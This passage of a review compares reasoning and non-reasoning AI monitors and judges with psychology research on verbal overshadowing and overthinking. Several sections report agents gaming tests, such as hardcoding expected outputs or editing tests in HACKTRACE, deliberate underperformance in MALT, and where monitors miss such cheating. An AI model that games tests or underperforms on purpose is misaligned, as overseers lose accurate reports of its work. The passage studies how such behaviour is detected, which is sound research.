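The errors of the most similar Claude models had a correlation of 0.78, so averaging two of them would reduce the spread of their errors by only about 6%, compared with 29% for two judges with unrelated errors. The true correlation may be lower, because any mistake in a reference score counts as an error for every judge.

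The researchers found that two cheap models often beat one run of an expensive model. As a low-cost option, they recommend combining Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, which together cost 4.4 cents per session, compared with 42 cents for Opus 4.8 with thinking on.

### Simple detectors that do not reason

A monitor can be simpler than a language model that reads the session and writes a verdict. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) compared such language models with simpler detectors on nine tasks that involve analysing a model's chain of thought or conversation. In one, the detector sees part of a chain of thought by the open model Qwen3-32B and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. In another, it decides whether the model reached its answer independently or deferred to a hint from a "Stanford professor".

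One of the detectors is a linear probe, which reads the hidden state of the model under observation:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers in the hidden state, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, so it takes almost no compute. But it needs access to the model's internals, which the developer of a closed model may not provide.

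A second detector, called TF-IDF, uses only the words. In its basic form, each word in a text gets the weight

weight = count in this text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

In a collection of 1,000 texts, a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of zero. A word that appears once in a given text and in ten texts overall gets a weight of log(100), or about 4.6, in that text. A simple classifier then learns which weighted words predict a "yes". It doesn't use word order, so it can't analyze the argument.

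Ivanova and colleagues trained these detectors on examples of each task. The competing monitor, GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning effort, received a description of the task and sometimes a few examples. Their main measure was the share of positive cases caught multiplied by the share of negative cases passed, so random guessing scores 0.25 and always answering "yes" scores zero.

The simpler methods, which also included more elaborate probes, beat the language-model monitor on six of the nine tasks. The gap was widest in predicting when reasoning would stop, where every kind of probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on problem types absent from its training data. GPT-5.2 predicted a stop far too often, and one version answered "yes" in every test case, although the correct answer was "no" in half. On the professor task, the monitor without examples scored 0.77 on familiar types of question and 0.46 on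 unfamiliar ones. The best probe, which could weigh different parts of the text, scored 0.67 on the unfamiliar questions, while TF-IDF fell from 0.65 to 0.40.

The comparison favoured the simple detectors because the researchers chose tasks on which GPT-5.2 did poorly, and because only the detectors learned from large sets of labelled cases. Part of the gap also came from where the threshold was set. On a task of predicting when Google's Gemma model would give up and issue a command to delete itself, GPT-5.2's scores ranked cases about as well as the probes' did, but its yes-or-no verdicts were worse. GPT-5.2 always reasoned, so the experiment cannot show whether reasoning helped or hurt it.

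*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on actual coding sessions. The agent, Qwen3-8B, could cheat on programming problems, for example by writing the expected outputs into its code or, in half the set-ups, by editing the tests. On problems outside the training data, TF-IDF ranked cheating above honest attempts with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.785 for another copy of Qwen3-8B prompted to act as a monitor. The monitor did poorly when the agent could edit the tests, scoring 0.672. When the agent could not edit them, the monitor scored 0.995, higher than TF-IDF's 0.967.

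The prompted monitor took 35.7 milliseconds per session, and the model needs 25.5 milliseconds to write a single token, so it must have given its verdict without reasoning first. A chain of thought might have helped it detect the edited tests. The trained detectors also had an advantage, because the researchers had prompted the agent to cheat in the same ways in the training and test sessions. When Jiang and colleagues tested two detectors that read the agent's hidden states on a different set of coding problems, one still scored 0.917, but the other fell to 0.634.

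### Giving a monitor more reasoning effort

The best evidence that monitors benefit from reasoning comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduces 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. The paper defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated or relied on a hint. In a test of many monitors watching GPT-5 Thinking, those that were reasoning models generally did better at higher effort. OpenAI's o4-mini, used as a monitor, improved faster with extra effort when it could read the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers.

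This is evidence against a general claim that reasoning makes monitors worse. It fits the poor results of the immediate verdicts in Apollo's second study, and GPT-5.2 might have done better on Ivanova and colleagues' tasks with more reasoning effort. The gains may have been faster because a long chain of thought gives a monitor more evidence to work through.

However, Ivanova and colleagues adopted OpenAI's measure, which is a poor guide to performance when false alarms must be rare. The invented shop monitor from the opening section scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 at its loose threshold and 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792 at its strict one, even though the loose threshold raises ten times as many false alarms. A monitor could therefore improve on this measure while becoming less useful to an operator with a strict limit on false alarms.

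In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected a scoring flaw in some of the evaluations. These evaluations change something in the agent's prompt and check whether the monitor can detect the effect, but the original scoring kept many cases where the apparent effect was only noise. The correction removed a misleading drop in one result about how training affects monitorability. They did not publish a new comparison of monitors at different effort levels.

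A smaller result suggests the opposite. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks an agent's planned action and tells the agent to proceed, revise the plan or refuse. The guardrail is based on Qwen3.5-9B, and turning on reasoning appeared to make it more cautious and increase false alarms. The researchers left reasoning off, which also saved time.

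### How far results from text judges apply to monitors

Long sessions remain difficult even for monitors that reason. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, which looked for reward hacking and gave their reasoning and a probability. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long tool-use sessions than on other material, and their recall was about 25 to 28 points lower. Those collections also differed from the other material in subject and in how people had labelled them, so length may not be the only cause.

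Better evidence can help a monitor without any change in its reasoning. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) found that GPT-5.2 detected 63% of reward hacks when it could compare sessions in a group, but 45% when it saw each one alone. More material can also make a monitor worse. When Quan and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning from the sessions, the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950, but that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B rose from 0.779 to 0.849.

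Quan and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer yes or no immediately. On collections left out of training, its average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but it became much more confident in some of its wrong answers. So a monitor can become overconfident without writing a chain of thought, and turning reasoning off does not guarantee useful scores at a strict threshold.

None of these studies compares recall with reasoning on and off at a 1% false positive rate, the measure that reasoning hurt most in the Apple experiment. The closest figure comes from *MALT* (2025), a collection of agent sessions from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. When monitors could read the agent's reasoning where it was available, the best ones caught 80% to 90% of reward hacking or deliberate underperformance at a 5% false positive rate. At that rate, 10,000 harmless sessions would produce 500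 false alarms.

For grading finished sessions, the evidence favours having the monitor write out a structured analysis, with extra thinking mainly for small models. This approach is less helpful for a monitor that must approve each action before it happens, like the classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code. The fastest of Apollo's strong judges took a median of about 20 seconds to grade a session, which would be a long wait before every command.

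## Describing a face and then failing to recognise it

Decades before developers told AI judges to reason first, psychologists were asking whether words can impair judgement. Their best-known example is verbal overshadowing, in which describing something can make a person worse at recognising it later. *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, 1990) reported this effect in experiments on eyewitness memory. Participants watched a short film of a staged bank robbery in which the robber wore no mask. Some then wrote a detailed description of his face, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then looked at eight photographs, including one of the robber, and either picked a photograph or answered that he was not there.

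In one version, participants waited 20 minutes before describing the robber and saw the line-up immediately afterwards. Of these, 39% picked him out, compared with 64% of those who had not described him. In another, they described him straight after the film and then did something else for ten minutes before the line-up. The rates were 49% and 71%. The result was surprising because recalling something usually strengthens the memory of it, and it mattered because police routinely ask witnesses for descriptions. But the samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the version with the early description ran from a drop of 44 percentage points to a drop of less than one.

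### Replications and a mistake in the protocol

Later experiments gave mixed results. *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined 29 comparisons with 2,018 participants and found a small but statistically significant loss. Even that estimate may have been too high. The published experiments included more significant results than studies of their size should produce, probably because unsuccessful experiments went unpublished.

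To get a better estimate, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories with the original film and photographs. They registered their plans in advance, and Schooler helped write the protocol. The organisers meant to copy the version with the late description but put the tasks in the wrong order. One laboratory spotted the mistake before anyone had analysed the data, and 22 laboratories then ran the intended version as well.

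The table shows the differences that Alogna and colleagues found and the average recognition rates from *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups* (Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, 2018).

| Order of tasks after the film | Laboratories | Recognised robber, no description | Recognised robber, description | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
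| Description, 20-minute puzzle, line-up | 31 | 55% | 51% | −4.0 (−7.2 to −0.9) |
| 20-minute puzzle, description, line-up | 22 | 54% | 38% | −16.3 (−20.5 to −12.1) |

All 22 laboratories that tested the late description found a loss of between 11 and 29 points. The early description produced a loss too small for any single laboratory to distinguish from zero, and ten of the 31 laboratories found that describing the robber helped. The loss became visible only when the researchers pooled the data, so anyone counting each laboratory as a success or a failure would have concluded that the early version did not replicate.

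The mistake was useful because it showed that timing matters a great deal. But changing the order of the tasks changed both the time between the film and the description and the time between the description and the line-up. If the harm comes from describing a face just before a line-up, it will rarely affect real witnesses, who usually describe the suspect well before the line-up. If it comes from waiting before giving a description, it could affect most of them.

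In *Nonlinear effect amplification*, Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues tested when the harm begins. They ran the experiment online with 4,501 American adults, who described the robber 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes after the film and all saw the line-up at about the same time. Describing him made almost no difference at 5 or 10 minutes, but lowered recognition by about 7 points at 15 minutes and 6 at 20. In a second experiment with 3,174 adults, the loss was 3 points at 11 minutes, 5 at 12.5 and 8 at 14.

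The loss at 14 minutes, when the line-up immediately followed the description, was close to the loss at 15 minutes, when another five minutes of puzzles separated the two. This suggests that the wait before the description matters more than the gap after it. Protzko and colleagues also conclude that memory becomes vulnerable quite suddenly, between about 12 and 14 minutes, but this is less certain. Calculated from their published counts, the average loss at 15 and 20 minutes is 6.4 points greater than the average at 5 and 10, with a standard error of about 2.7. That is reasonable evidence that late descriptions do more harm, but the difference between 10 and 15 minutes alone could be chance, so the onset may well be gradual.

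The online effect was also less than half as large as the laboratory effect, and recognition was much poorer overall, at about 30% without a description. In pilot tests, the effect disappeared when people used phones or tablets. Verbal overshadowing is therefore real, but its size depends on details that a witness or police officer would hardly notice.

### Interference from the description, or a change in how people look

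Schooler and Engstler-Schooler proposed that people confuse their memory of the description with their memory of the face. Faces are hard to describe, so the description leaves out most of what made the face recognisable and may add errors. At the line-up, the witness partly compares the photographs with that description instead of with their memory of the face.

If this is right, describing something should impair recognition most in people who perceive more than they can put into words. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reviews several experiments that support this. In one, people tasted a wine, described it or did something else, and then tried to pick it out from others. Describing the wine made regular wine drinkers with no training worse at recognising it. It did not impair trained experts, who had the vocabulary, or people who did not drink wine, who presumably noticed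 little that they could not describe.

People choose whether to study wine, so those groups may have differed in other ways. Melcher and Schooler (2004) avoided this problem by providing the training. Participants learned to sort mushrooms by appearance, heard a lecture about mushrooms or had no training. Those who practised sorting became more vulnerable to the effect than those with no training. Description therefore seems to do more harm when people's perception has improved but their vocabulary has not.

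But the content of the description cannot be the whole explanation. In many experiments, people who wrote better descriptions were no better at recognising the face. Describing one face also made people worse at recognising a different face that they had seen but not described. In another experiment, describing a car impaired memory for a face, even though errors in a description of a car should not be confused with facial features.

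These results fit better with a change in how people look at the line-up. People normally recognise a face as a whole, but they describe it feature by feature, and they may keep examining features separately when they see the photographs. Chin and Schooler cite an experiment that produced a similar effect without having participants describe the face. After watching the robbery film, some participants saw large letters made of small letters and had to name the small ones. They recognised the robber less often than people who had read an unrelated text, while participants who named the large letters recognised him more often.

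This account also explains why the harm can wear off. In other experiments, the harm disappeared when participants listened to music or worked on a maze between the description and the line-up. *When do words hurt?* (2014) found that the effect can weaken or even reverse, depending on whether the final task requires people to use the whole image or its parts. The account's main weakness, as Chin and Schooler acknowledged, was that hardly anyone had measured the proposed shift directly, for example by testing whether people notice small letters more after describing a face.

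Monzel, Handlogten and Reuter (2024), in *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia*, found the effect in 70 ordinary participants but not in 61 people who cannot form mental images. Describing a face might therefore impair recognition by competing with a mental picture of it. The evidence is only suggestive, because in groups of this size an effect can easily appear in one and not the other by chance.

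### Worse memory or greater caution?

A simpler possibility is that describing a face makes people realise how little they remember, so they become more reluctant to pick anyone. In the terms used for AI monitors, their threshold would have risen, but they might still be just as good at telling the robber from an innocent man.

The original experiments could not test this because the robber was always in the line-up, so a cautious witness who answered "not present" was always wrong. The replications had the same limitation, but participants' errors fit the idea. Among people who failed to identify the robber, those who had described him were less likely to pick an innocent man and more likely to say that he was absent.

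Clare and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Verbalizing facial memory*, used line-ups with and without the culprit. People who had described the culprit were more reluctant to choose anyone from either kind. When participants had to choose someone, describing the culprit had no effect. This is strong evidence that giving a description raises people's threshold for choosing, although Chin and Schooler point to other experiments where it impaired recognition even when people had to choose.

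In the most informative test, Wilson and colleagues used the robbery film in four experiments with about 3,900 participants and included trials in which the robber was absent. Two experiments used a line-up of six photographs, and the other two used a single photograph that participants had to accept or reject. The table gives the share of participants who correctly identified the robber and the share who identified an innocent suspect. For the line-up experiments, the second figure is an estimate.

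| Description and test | Correct, no description | Correct, description | False, no description | False, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after film, line-up | 49% | 52% | 11% | 9% |
| Straight after film, one photograph | 65% | 57% | 29% | 18% |
| 20 minutes later, line-up | 62% | 38% | 9% | 7% |
| 20 minutes later, one photograph | 68% | 43% | 25% | 17% |

False identifications fell in all four experiments, so describing the robber consistently made people more cautious. To see whether it also impaired their ability to tell him apart, we can use two standard measures from signal detection theory:

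discrimination = z(correct rate) − z(false rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(correct rate) + z(false rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The calculation is simplest for the single photographs, where participants who described the robber straight after the film had their threshold rise from 0.08 to 0.37. Their discrimination rose from 0.94 to 1.09, which could easily be chance. When participants waited 20 minutes, the threshold rose from 0.10 to 0.57 and discrimination fell from 1.14 to 0.78.

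We can also use these figures to estimate how much each change contributed to the fall in correct identifications from 68% to 43%. If only the threshold had changed, the rate would have fallen to about 50%. The loss of discrimination accounts for the remaining 7 points. So the late description made people worse at recognising the robber, but most of the drop in that experiment came from greater caution.

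Wilson and colleagues reached the same conclusion about discrimination by comparing results across levels of confidence. When people gave their descriptions late, the area under the curve (the equivalent of AUROC for a monitor) fell significantly for both line-ups and single photographs. It did not change significantly for either when they gave them early. Smith and Flowe (2015), in *ROC analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect*, also found that people who gave no description discriminated better than those who gave an ordinary one.

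It is hard to tell how much of the loss in recognition comes from greater caution and how much from poorer discrimination. Protzko and colleagues estimated this by leaving out everyone who answered "not present". By this rough method, greater caution explained only a tenth of the loss when people gave a description after 15 minutes, but all of it after 20. Memory seems unlikely to have recovered in those five minutes, so the method is probably too noisy to separate the two causes reliably.

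*Verbalisation and Eyewitness Identification* (Fazlić, Deljkić and Bull, 2026), a recent replication of both versions with a total of 200 students in Sarajevo, found more caution after a late description but no drop in correct identifications. Of the students who gave a late description, 48% identified the robber, compared with 42% of those who gave none, while "not present" answers rose from 10% to 22%. Fazlić and colleagues attribute this rise to a higher threshold for choosing someone, but a higher threshold alone should have reduced correct identifications too. With only about 50 people in each group, the margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the experiment does little to weaken the result from 22 laboratories.

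### Why a late description does more harm

Wilson and colleagues suggest that descriptions become more generic as memory fades. They counted words for features that distinguished the robber from the other men in the photographs, and words for features that all the men shared. Participants who waited 20 minutes used fewer words for the distinguishing features but about as many for the shared ones. If they then relied on their descriptions, they would have had less to help them pick the robber out of the line-up.

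In a further test, 128 people who had not seen the film each read one of the descriptions and tried to find the robber. They succeeded 14% of the time with an early description and 3% with a late one. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, so even the early descriptions seem to have helped little. The late ones apparently led readers to the wrong men, though the other photographs may also have matched a typical description better than the robber's did.

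### Giving reasons for a preference

Recognising a face depends on memory, whereas an AI judge more often has to say which of several things is better. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler studied this kind of judgement in *Thinking Too Much* (1991). They had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had ranked for a consumer magazine. Half of the students listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it. The correlation between students' ratings and the experts' rankings averaged 0.11 for those who listed reasons and 0.55 for those who did not.

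The proposed explanation is that people do not fully know why they like a jam. When asked for reasons, they mention whatever is easy to name, such as its chunkiness, and then adjust their preference to match. The reasons may sound sensible but give too much weight to something that barely influenced their first impression.

Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of quality, because a student may prefer a jam that experts dislike. The second study in the same paper therefore looked at how students choose college courses, a choice with more serious consequences. Some students analysed their reasons, others rated every attribute of every course, and a third group did neither. Both kinds of analysis led to choices that agreed less with expert opinion. Rating every attribute seemed to do harm in a different way, by making the courses look more alike.

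Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict the results of games in the last-sixteen round of the American college tournament. Those who analysed their reasons first picked fewer winners than those told not to. Real results are a better standard than expert taste, but the round has only eight games. All the participants were predicting the same few games, so one or two surprises could have decided which group did better. Far less evidence supports the basketball and jam findings than the face findings.

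### The claim that people choose better when distracted

Dijksterhuis and colleagues argued in a 2006 paper in *Science* that people make complicated choices better when they are not consciously thinking about them. Participants read about four imaginary cars, one with clearly more good features than the others. Some then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved word puzzles for the same time. When each car had twelve features, roughly 60% of the distracted participants chose the best one, compared with about a quarter of those who had thought about the cars. When each car had only four features, thinking about them did not make the choices worse.

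This popular result has not held up. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated this kind of experiment with 399 participants, under the conditions that supporters considered most favourable, and found no benefit from distraction. They also combined the earlier experiments and found that the positive results came from studies with small samples. The original result should perhaps have raised suspicion anyway, because a quarter is what people would score by choosing among four cars at random. It would be odd if four minutes of thought wiped out everything they had learned about the cars.

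The failure of this claim removes the best-known evidence that deliberation harms complex decisions in particular. It is not evidence against verbal overshadowing, which concerns putting something into words rather than thinking about it.

### How far the comparison with AI judges goes

Some AI judges seem to lose fine distinctions when they explain themselves, as the small Llama judge did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. It may have been unable to express in a few words what made one text slightly better. The jam study suggests a related problem, in which a judge gives weight to a reason because it is easy to state. Something similar may have happened when a judge criticised a missing detail about tuning forks and then changed its correct answer to a medical question.

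Unlike a witness describing a face, a text judge works with material that is already verbal. The witness has to put the face into words and loses most of it in the process, whereas the judge can quote the sentence it flags. The largest recognition losses in the face experiments came when people described a face from memory at least 15 minutes after seeing it. A judge reading a prompt has no comparable delay, because the whole text remains available while it reasons.

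The effect can still occur with verbal material. Chin and Schooler describe an experiment in which people rated how well pairs of stories matched. Some pairs shared only surface details such as names and places, while others had the same underlying structure. People who listed reasons for their ratings gave all the pairs higher scores and were worse at telling the two kinds apart. Chin and Schooler also cite evidence that talking through a problem impairs people on puzzles that require a sudden insight, but not on those they can solve step by step. This resembles the pattern in AI judges, which gain most from reasoning in mathematics and code. The effect may therefore depend on whether the judgement can be broken into steps that words express well, rather than on whether the material is verbal.

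The comparison between witnesses and AI monitors is weakest on the reliability of confident verdicts, which matters most for monitoring. In Wilson and colleagues' line-up experiment with late descriptions, 91% of the suspects identified with high confidence were guilty when witnesses had described the robber, compared with 95% when they had not, and the difference was not significant. With single photographs, the figure was 87% either way. Describing the robber made witnesses more hesitant, but their confident answers remained about as trustworthy. Reasoning had nearly the opposite effect on AI safety filters, often making them certain about the harmless texts they still flagged.

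## Tasks on which thinking hurts people, tried on language models

If putting thoughts into words makes people worse at some tasks, a chain of thought might make language models worse at the same ones. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested this idea on six tasks from the psychological literature. They predicted that a chain of thought would lower a model's accuracy on only some of them, those where verbal thinking hurts people because of a limitation that models share. For example, the details of a face are hard to put into words for both people and models, but a model with a long list in its prompt does not share a person's difficulty in remembering it.

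The second condition is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to refute, because whenever a task doesn't match it, it is easy to find a difference between people and models that would explain why.

### Strings from a hidden grammar

In artificial grammar learning, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then decide which new strings follow the same rules. They can usually do this without being able to explain how. Fallshore and Schooler (1993) found that people did worse when they had to put their thinking into words, but not every experiment of this kind has found this effect.

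The hidden rules are a small network of points and arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from start to finish spells out a valid string. Liu and colleagues generated 100 of these networks and showed each model 15 valid strings from one of them, followed by a new string to accept or reject. Half the new strings were valid and half had one wrong letter, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

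| Model | Immediate answer | After a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 |

Seven of the eight models did worse after a chain of thought, but only GPT-4o, the one model that was good at the task to begin with, lost more than nine points. After reasoning, all eight scored between 51% and 68%, perhaps because each had replaced its first impression with a similarly weak rule.

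The paper's headline figure, a loss of 36.3 points, compares two different models. On a subset of 440 problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning. GPT-4o's own accuracy on a subset of that size fell 31.5 points, from 94.0% to 62.5%, when it used a chain of thought. Nobody knows how o1-preview would have scored if it had answered immediately.

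In one of its mistakes, GPT-4o rejected the valid string DGBDQC. It listed the letters it had seen in each position, wrote that all the examples had seven letters, and rejected the new string for having six. Only six of the fifteen examples had seven letters, and five had six. Looking at neighbouring letters would have worked better, because all five pairs in DGBDQC (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) occur in the examples. GPT-4o's error was a false statement about the strings, not a failure to describe a subtle pattern, but one example can't show which kind of error was more common.

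Telling GPT-4o to use neighbouring pairs raised its accuracy only to 68.4%. Having it write five lines of thought and vote for the best gave 64.6%. Reasoning also lowered accuracy on simpler networks, from 88.6% to 76.6% with five points and from 83.7% to 66.5% with four. With three points, GPT-4o was always right with or without reasoning.

*The Curse of CoT* (2025) found the same pattern in other tasks where a model has to infer a rule from examples. Models consistently did better when they answered immediately than when they wrote a chain of thought first. The paper's explanation is that a reasoned answer depends on both the rule the model writes down and its unwritten recognition of the pattern. The written rule is often wrong. The unwritten recognition often leads to the right answer anyway, but it works less well after a long stretch of written reasoning.

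Relying less on learned patterns is sometimes desirable. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the grammar result by testing whether reasoning also weakens the associations behind social stereotypes. Reasoning reduced bias in some cases, but the experiments also found limits to the proposed link with artificial grammars.

### Matching faces

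For the second task, Liu and colleagues adapted the robbery experiment from the previous section. A model saw an artificial picture of a face and had to find the same person among five other pictures. All the faces shared the same age group, race, gender, eye colour and hair, so a short description was not enough to tell them apart.

All six models did worse when they reasoned first. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 66.0% to 54.6%, Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8% to 94.8%. The other two, both open models, scored below the 20% expected from guessing, with or without reasoning. Weaker models often replied that all the pictures showed the same person. In one wrong answer, GPT-4o chose a face for its ear shape and hairstyle, although every candidate had hair of the same colour, length and type.

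This looks like verbal overshadowing, but the models could see all the pictures while they reasoned, whereas the witnesses had to rely on memory. GPT-4o also fell from 61% to 32% in an easier version, where the faces did not share a description and words should have helped. That was more than twice the loss in the original version, so much of the loss may come from something other than the limits of language, such as difficulty in reasoning about several images. To check whether GPT-4o was merely mixing up the order of the pictures, the researchers asked it whether two pictures showed the same person. Accuracy again fell, from 72% to 62%, but with only 100 problems the difference could be chance.

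### A rule with exceptions

In the third task, the model sorted ten vehicles into two classes, guessing and getting feedback. It went through the list until it got all ten right, up to a limit of 15 times. One feature, such as driving on glaciers or in jungles, indicated the right class for about eight of the ten vehicles, while the licence plate identified each vehicle. Williams and colleagues (2013) had found that people who tried to explain the classes learned more slowly, because they kept looking for a general rule.

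Models also needed more passes through the list when they reasoned. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered immediately and 12.5 when it reasoned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 to 6.4 passes, and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5. With reasoning, GPT-4o did better on the first pass, when it had only general knowledge to use, but then stalled at about eight correct answers out of ten.

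The earlier vehicles and their correct classes stayed in the prompt, so the model only had to find the matching plate and copy its class. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore the other features and look for a matching plate, it got every list right by the second pass, with or without a chain of thought. The harm therefore came from what the model reasoned about. Clear instructions removed it, much as rubrics helped the small Qwen3 judges on safety pairs.

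### Three tasks that did not carry over

People who explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. On one collection of similar problems, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 55.6% to 81.6%. It lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate model when none used reasoning, from 73.2% to 68.2%, and that of Claude 3 Opus by about four points. The researchers note that the people in the original study had no training in logic, whereas the models had seen a lot of it.

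Another task describes two cups, one with water and one empty, and asks how much water the empty cup needs for the water in both to reach the rim at the same angle when tilted. People answer better when they imagine tilting the cups than when they reason in words. Reasoning made no statistically significant difference for the five models tested, probably because they have no comparable sense of movement for words to interfere with. With 100 problems, however, the test could detect only a large effect.

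In the last task, the model had to choose the best of four flats, each with 80 described features. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 50% to 62% when the flats were close in quality and from 81% to 95% when one was clearly better. GPT-4o improved only in the clearest cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did much worse because it often reasoned without giving an answer. The human version of the task comes from the same line of research as the car-choice experiment, which a larger study failed to replicate. Thinking may not hurt people on this task either, so the models' gains are weak evidence of a difference between people and models.

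Liu and colleagues tested whether psychology had led them to unusually harmful cases by comparing their 50 results with 378 from *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), a broad survey of chain-of-thought prompting. They drew 50 of the survey's results at random 100,000 times, and no draw had as large an average loss as theirs. This test makes the difference look more certain than it is, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and several models tend to fail on the same one. Three of the six tasks showed a clear loss, so psychology looks useful for finding tasks where reasoning hurts, but unreliable for predicting whether it will hurt on a given task.

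### Where reasoning usually helps

*To CoT or not to CoT?* covered more than 100 papers and added new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. A chain of thought helped greatly with mathematics and logic and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Most of the benefit came from carrying out the steps of a calculation, and specialised software did that better.

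More recent models fit this account only in part. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The reasoning versions did better on four of six benchmarks. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the ordinary versions scored higher (58.4%, compared with 54.1%). The ordinary versions skipped necessary steps in more of their responses (34.2%, compared with 20.3%), but often still reached the right answer.

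Much of the benefit of reasoning came from recovering after a mistake. On mathematics problems, the reasoning versions still reached the right answer in 40.8% of responses that contained a detected failure, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary versions. On LogiQA2, the reasoning versions recovered in 11.1% of such responses and the ordinary versions in 24.5%. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that doing well on LogiQA2 mainly depends on quickly recognizing an argument's form. That may be right, but a developer who knew only that the test involved logic would have expected reasoning to help.

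Those versions also differed in training, whereas *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) ran the same models with thinking on and off. One task was to decide whether a string is a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions. When the prompt contained no examples, thinking raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. With four examples, thinking lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6%. Here thinking acted much like a stricter threshold for accepting a string, since nearly all the extra errors were palindromes that the model rejected. It accepted 90.8% of palindromes with thinking off and 77.3% with it on, and it almost never accepted a non-palindrome in either mode.

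A palindrome is easy to check in written steps, so this loss doesn't fit the explanation based on the limits of language. The examples may have contributed, because they showed answers with no reasoning before them. Gemma4-31B, another open model, did about equally well in both modes on four of the tasks, where its accuracy was already high.

*BrainBench* (2026) also found that longer thinking both helped and hurt models on common-sense questions. It helped them understand what a speaker meant in a social situation, but it sometimes led them to abandon a correct first answer on trick questions about wording or simple physics.

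### Correct answers that the model later abandons

A comparison of final answers cannot show whether a reasoning model never found the right answer or found it and then moved on. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, examined this in five open models that answer questions about images. They cut each chain of thought after every step, including before the first, and made the model answer from what it had written so far. A question counts as lost if the model was right at some point but wrong at the end:

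share lost = share right at some point − share right at the end

The table gives percentages for three model-test pairings. The "gained" column is the share right at some point minus the share right without reasoning.

| Model and test | Right without reasoning | Right at some point | Right at the end | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker, general questions about images | 62.7 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 14.0 | 13.7 |
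| VL-Rethinker, science diagrams | 82.4 | 90.7 | 83.6 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| R1-VL, mathematics with diagrams | 26.2 | 68.5 | 52.8 | 42.3 | 15.7 |

On the general questions, reasoning led VL-Rethinker to many new right answers but lost it nearly as many, so its final accuracy barely changed. On the mathematics test, the share of losses was similar, but the gains were about three times as large. Whether reasoning helps a judge likewise depends on whether it corrects more verdicts than it spoils.

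The method exaggerates the losses somewhat, because a model that switches between options may briefly land on the right one by luck. A model that guessed at random each time, ten times among four options, would pick the right one at least once 94% of the time. But luck should matter less on questions without a list of options, and the losses on those were larger (24%, compared with 11% for multiple choice). An operator cannot stop the model at its first correct answer without already knowing the answer. Common methods of stopping early cut the unnecessary reasoning by up to half but did not prevent the losses.

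*Does Thinking More Always Help?* found that accuracy rose and then fell as prompts such as "Wait" made models continue reasoning. It attributes the fall to answers becoming more variable as the reasoning lengthens.

### Distraction in long reasoning

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning would make models perform worse. In one task, the model read that you have an apple and an orange, followed by up to five irrelevant statements, for instance about probabilities, and had to answer how many fruits you have. The correct answer was always two.

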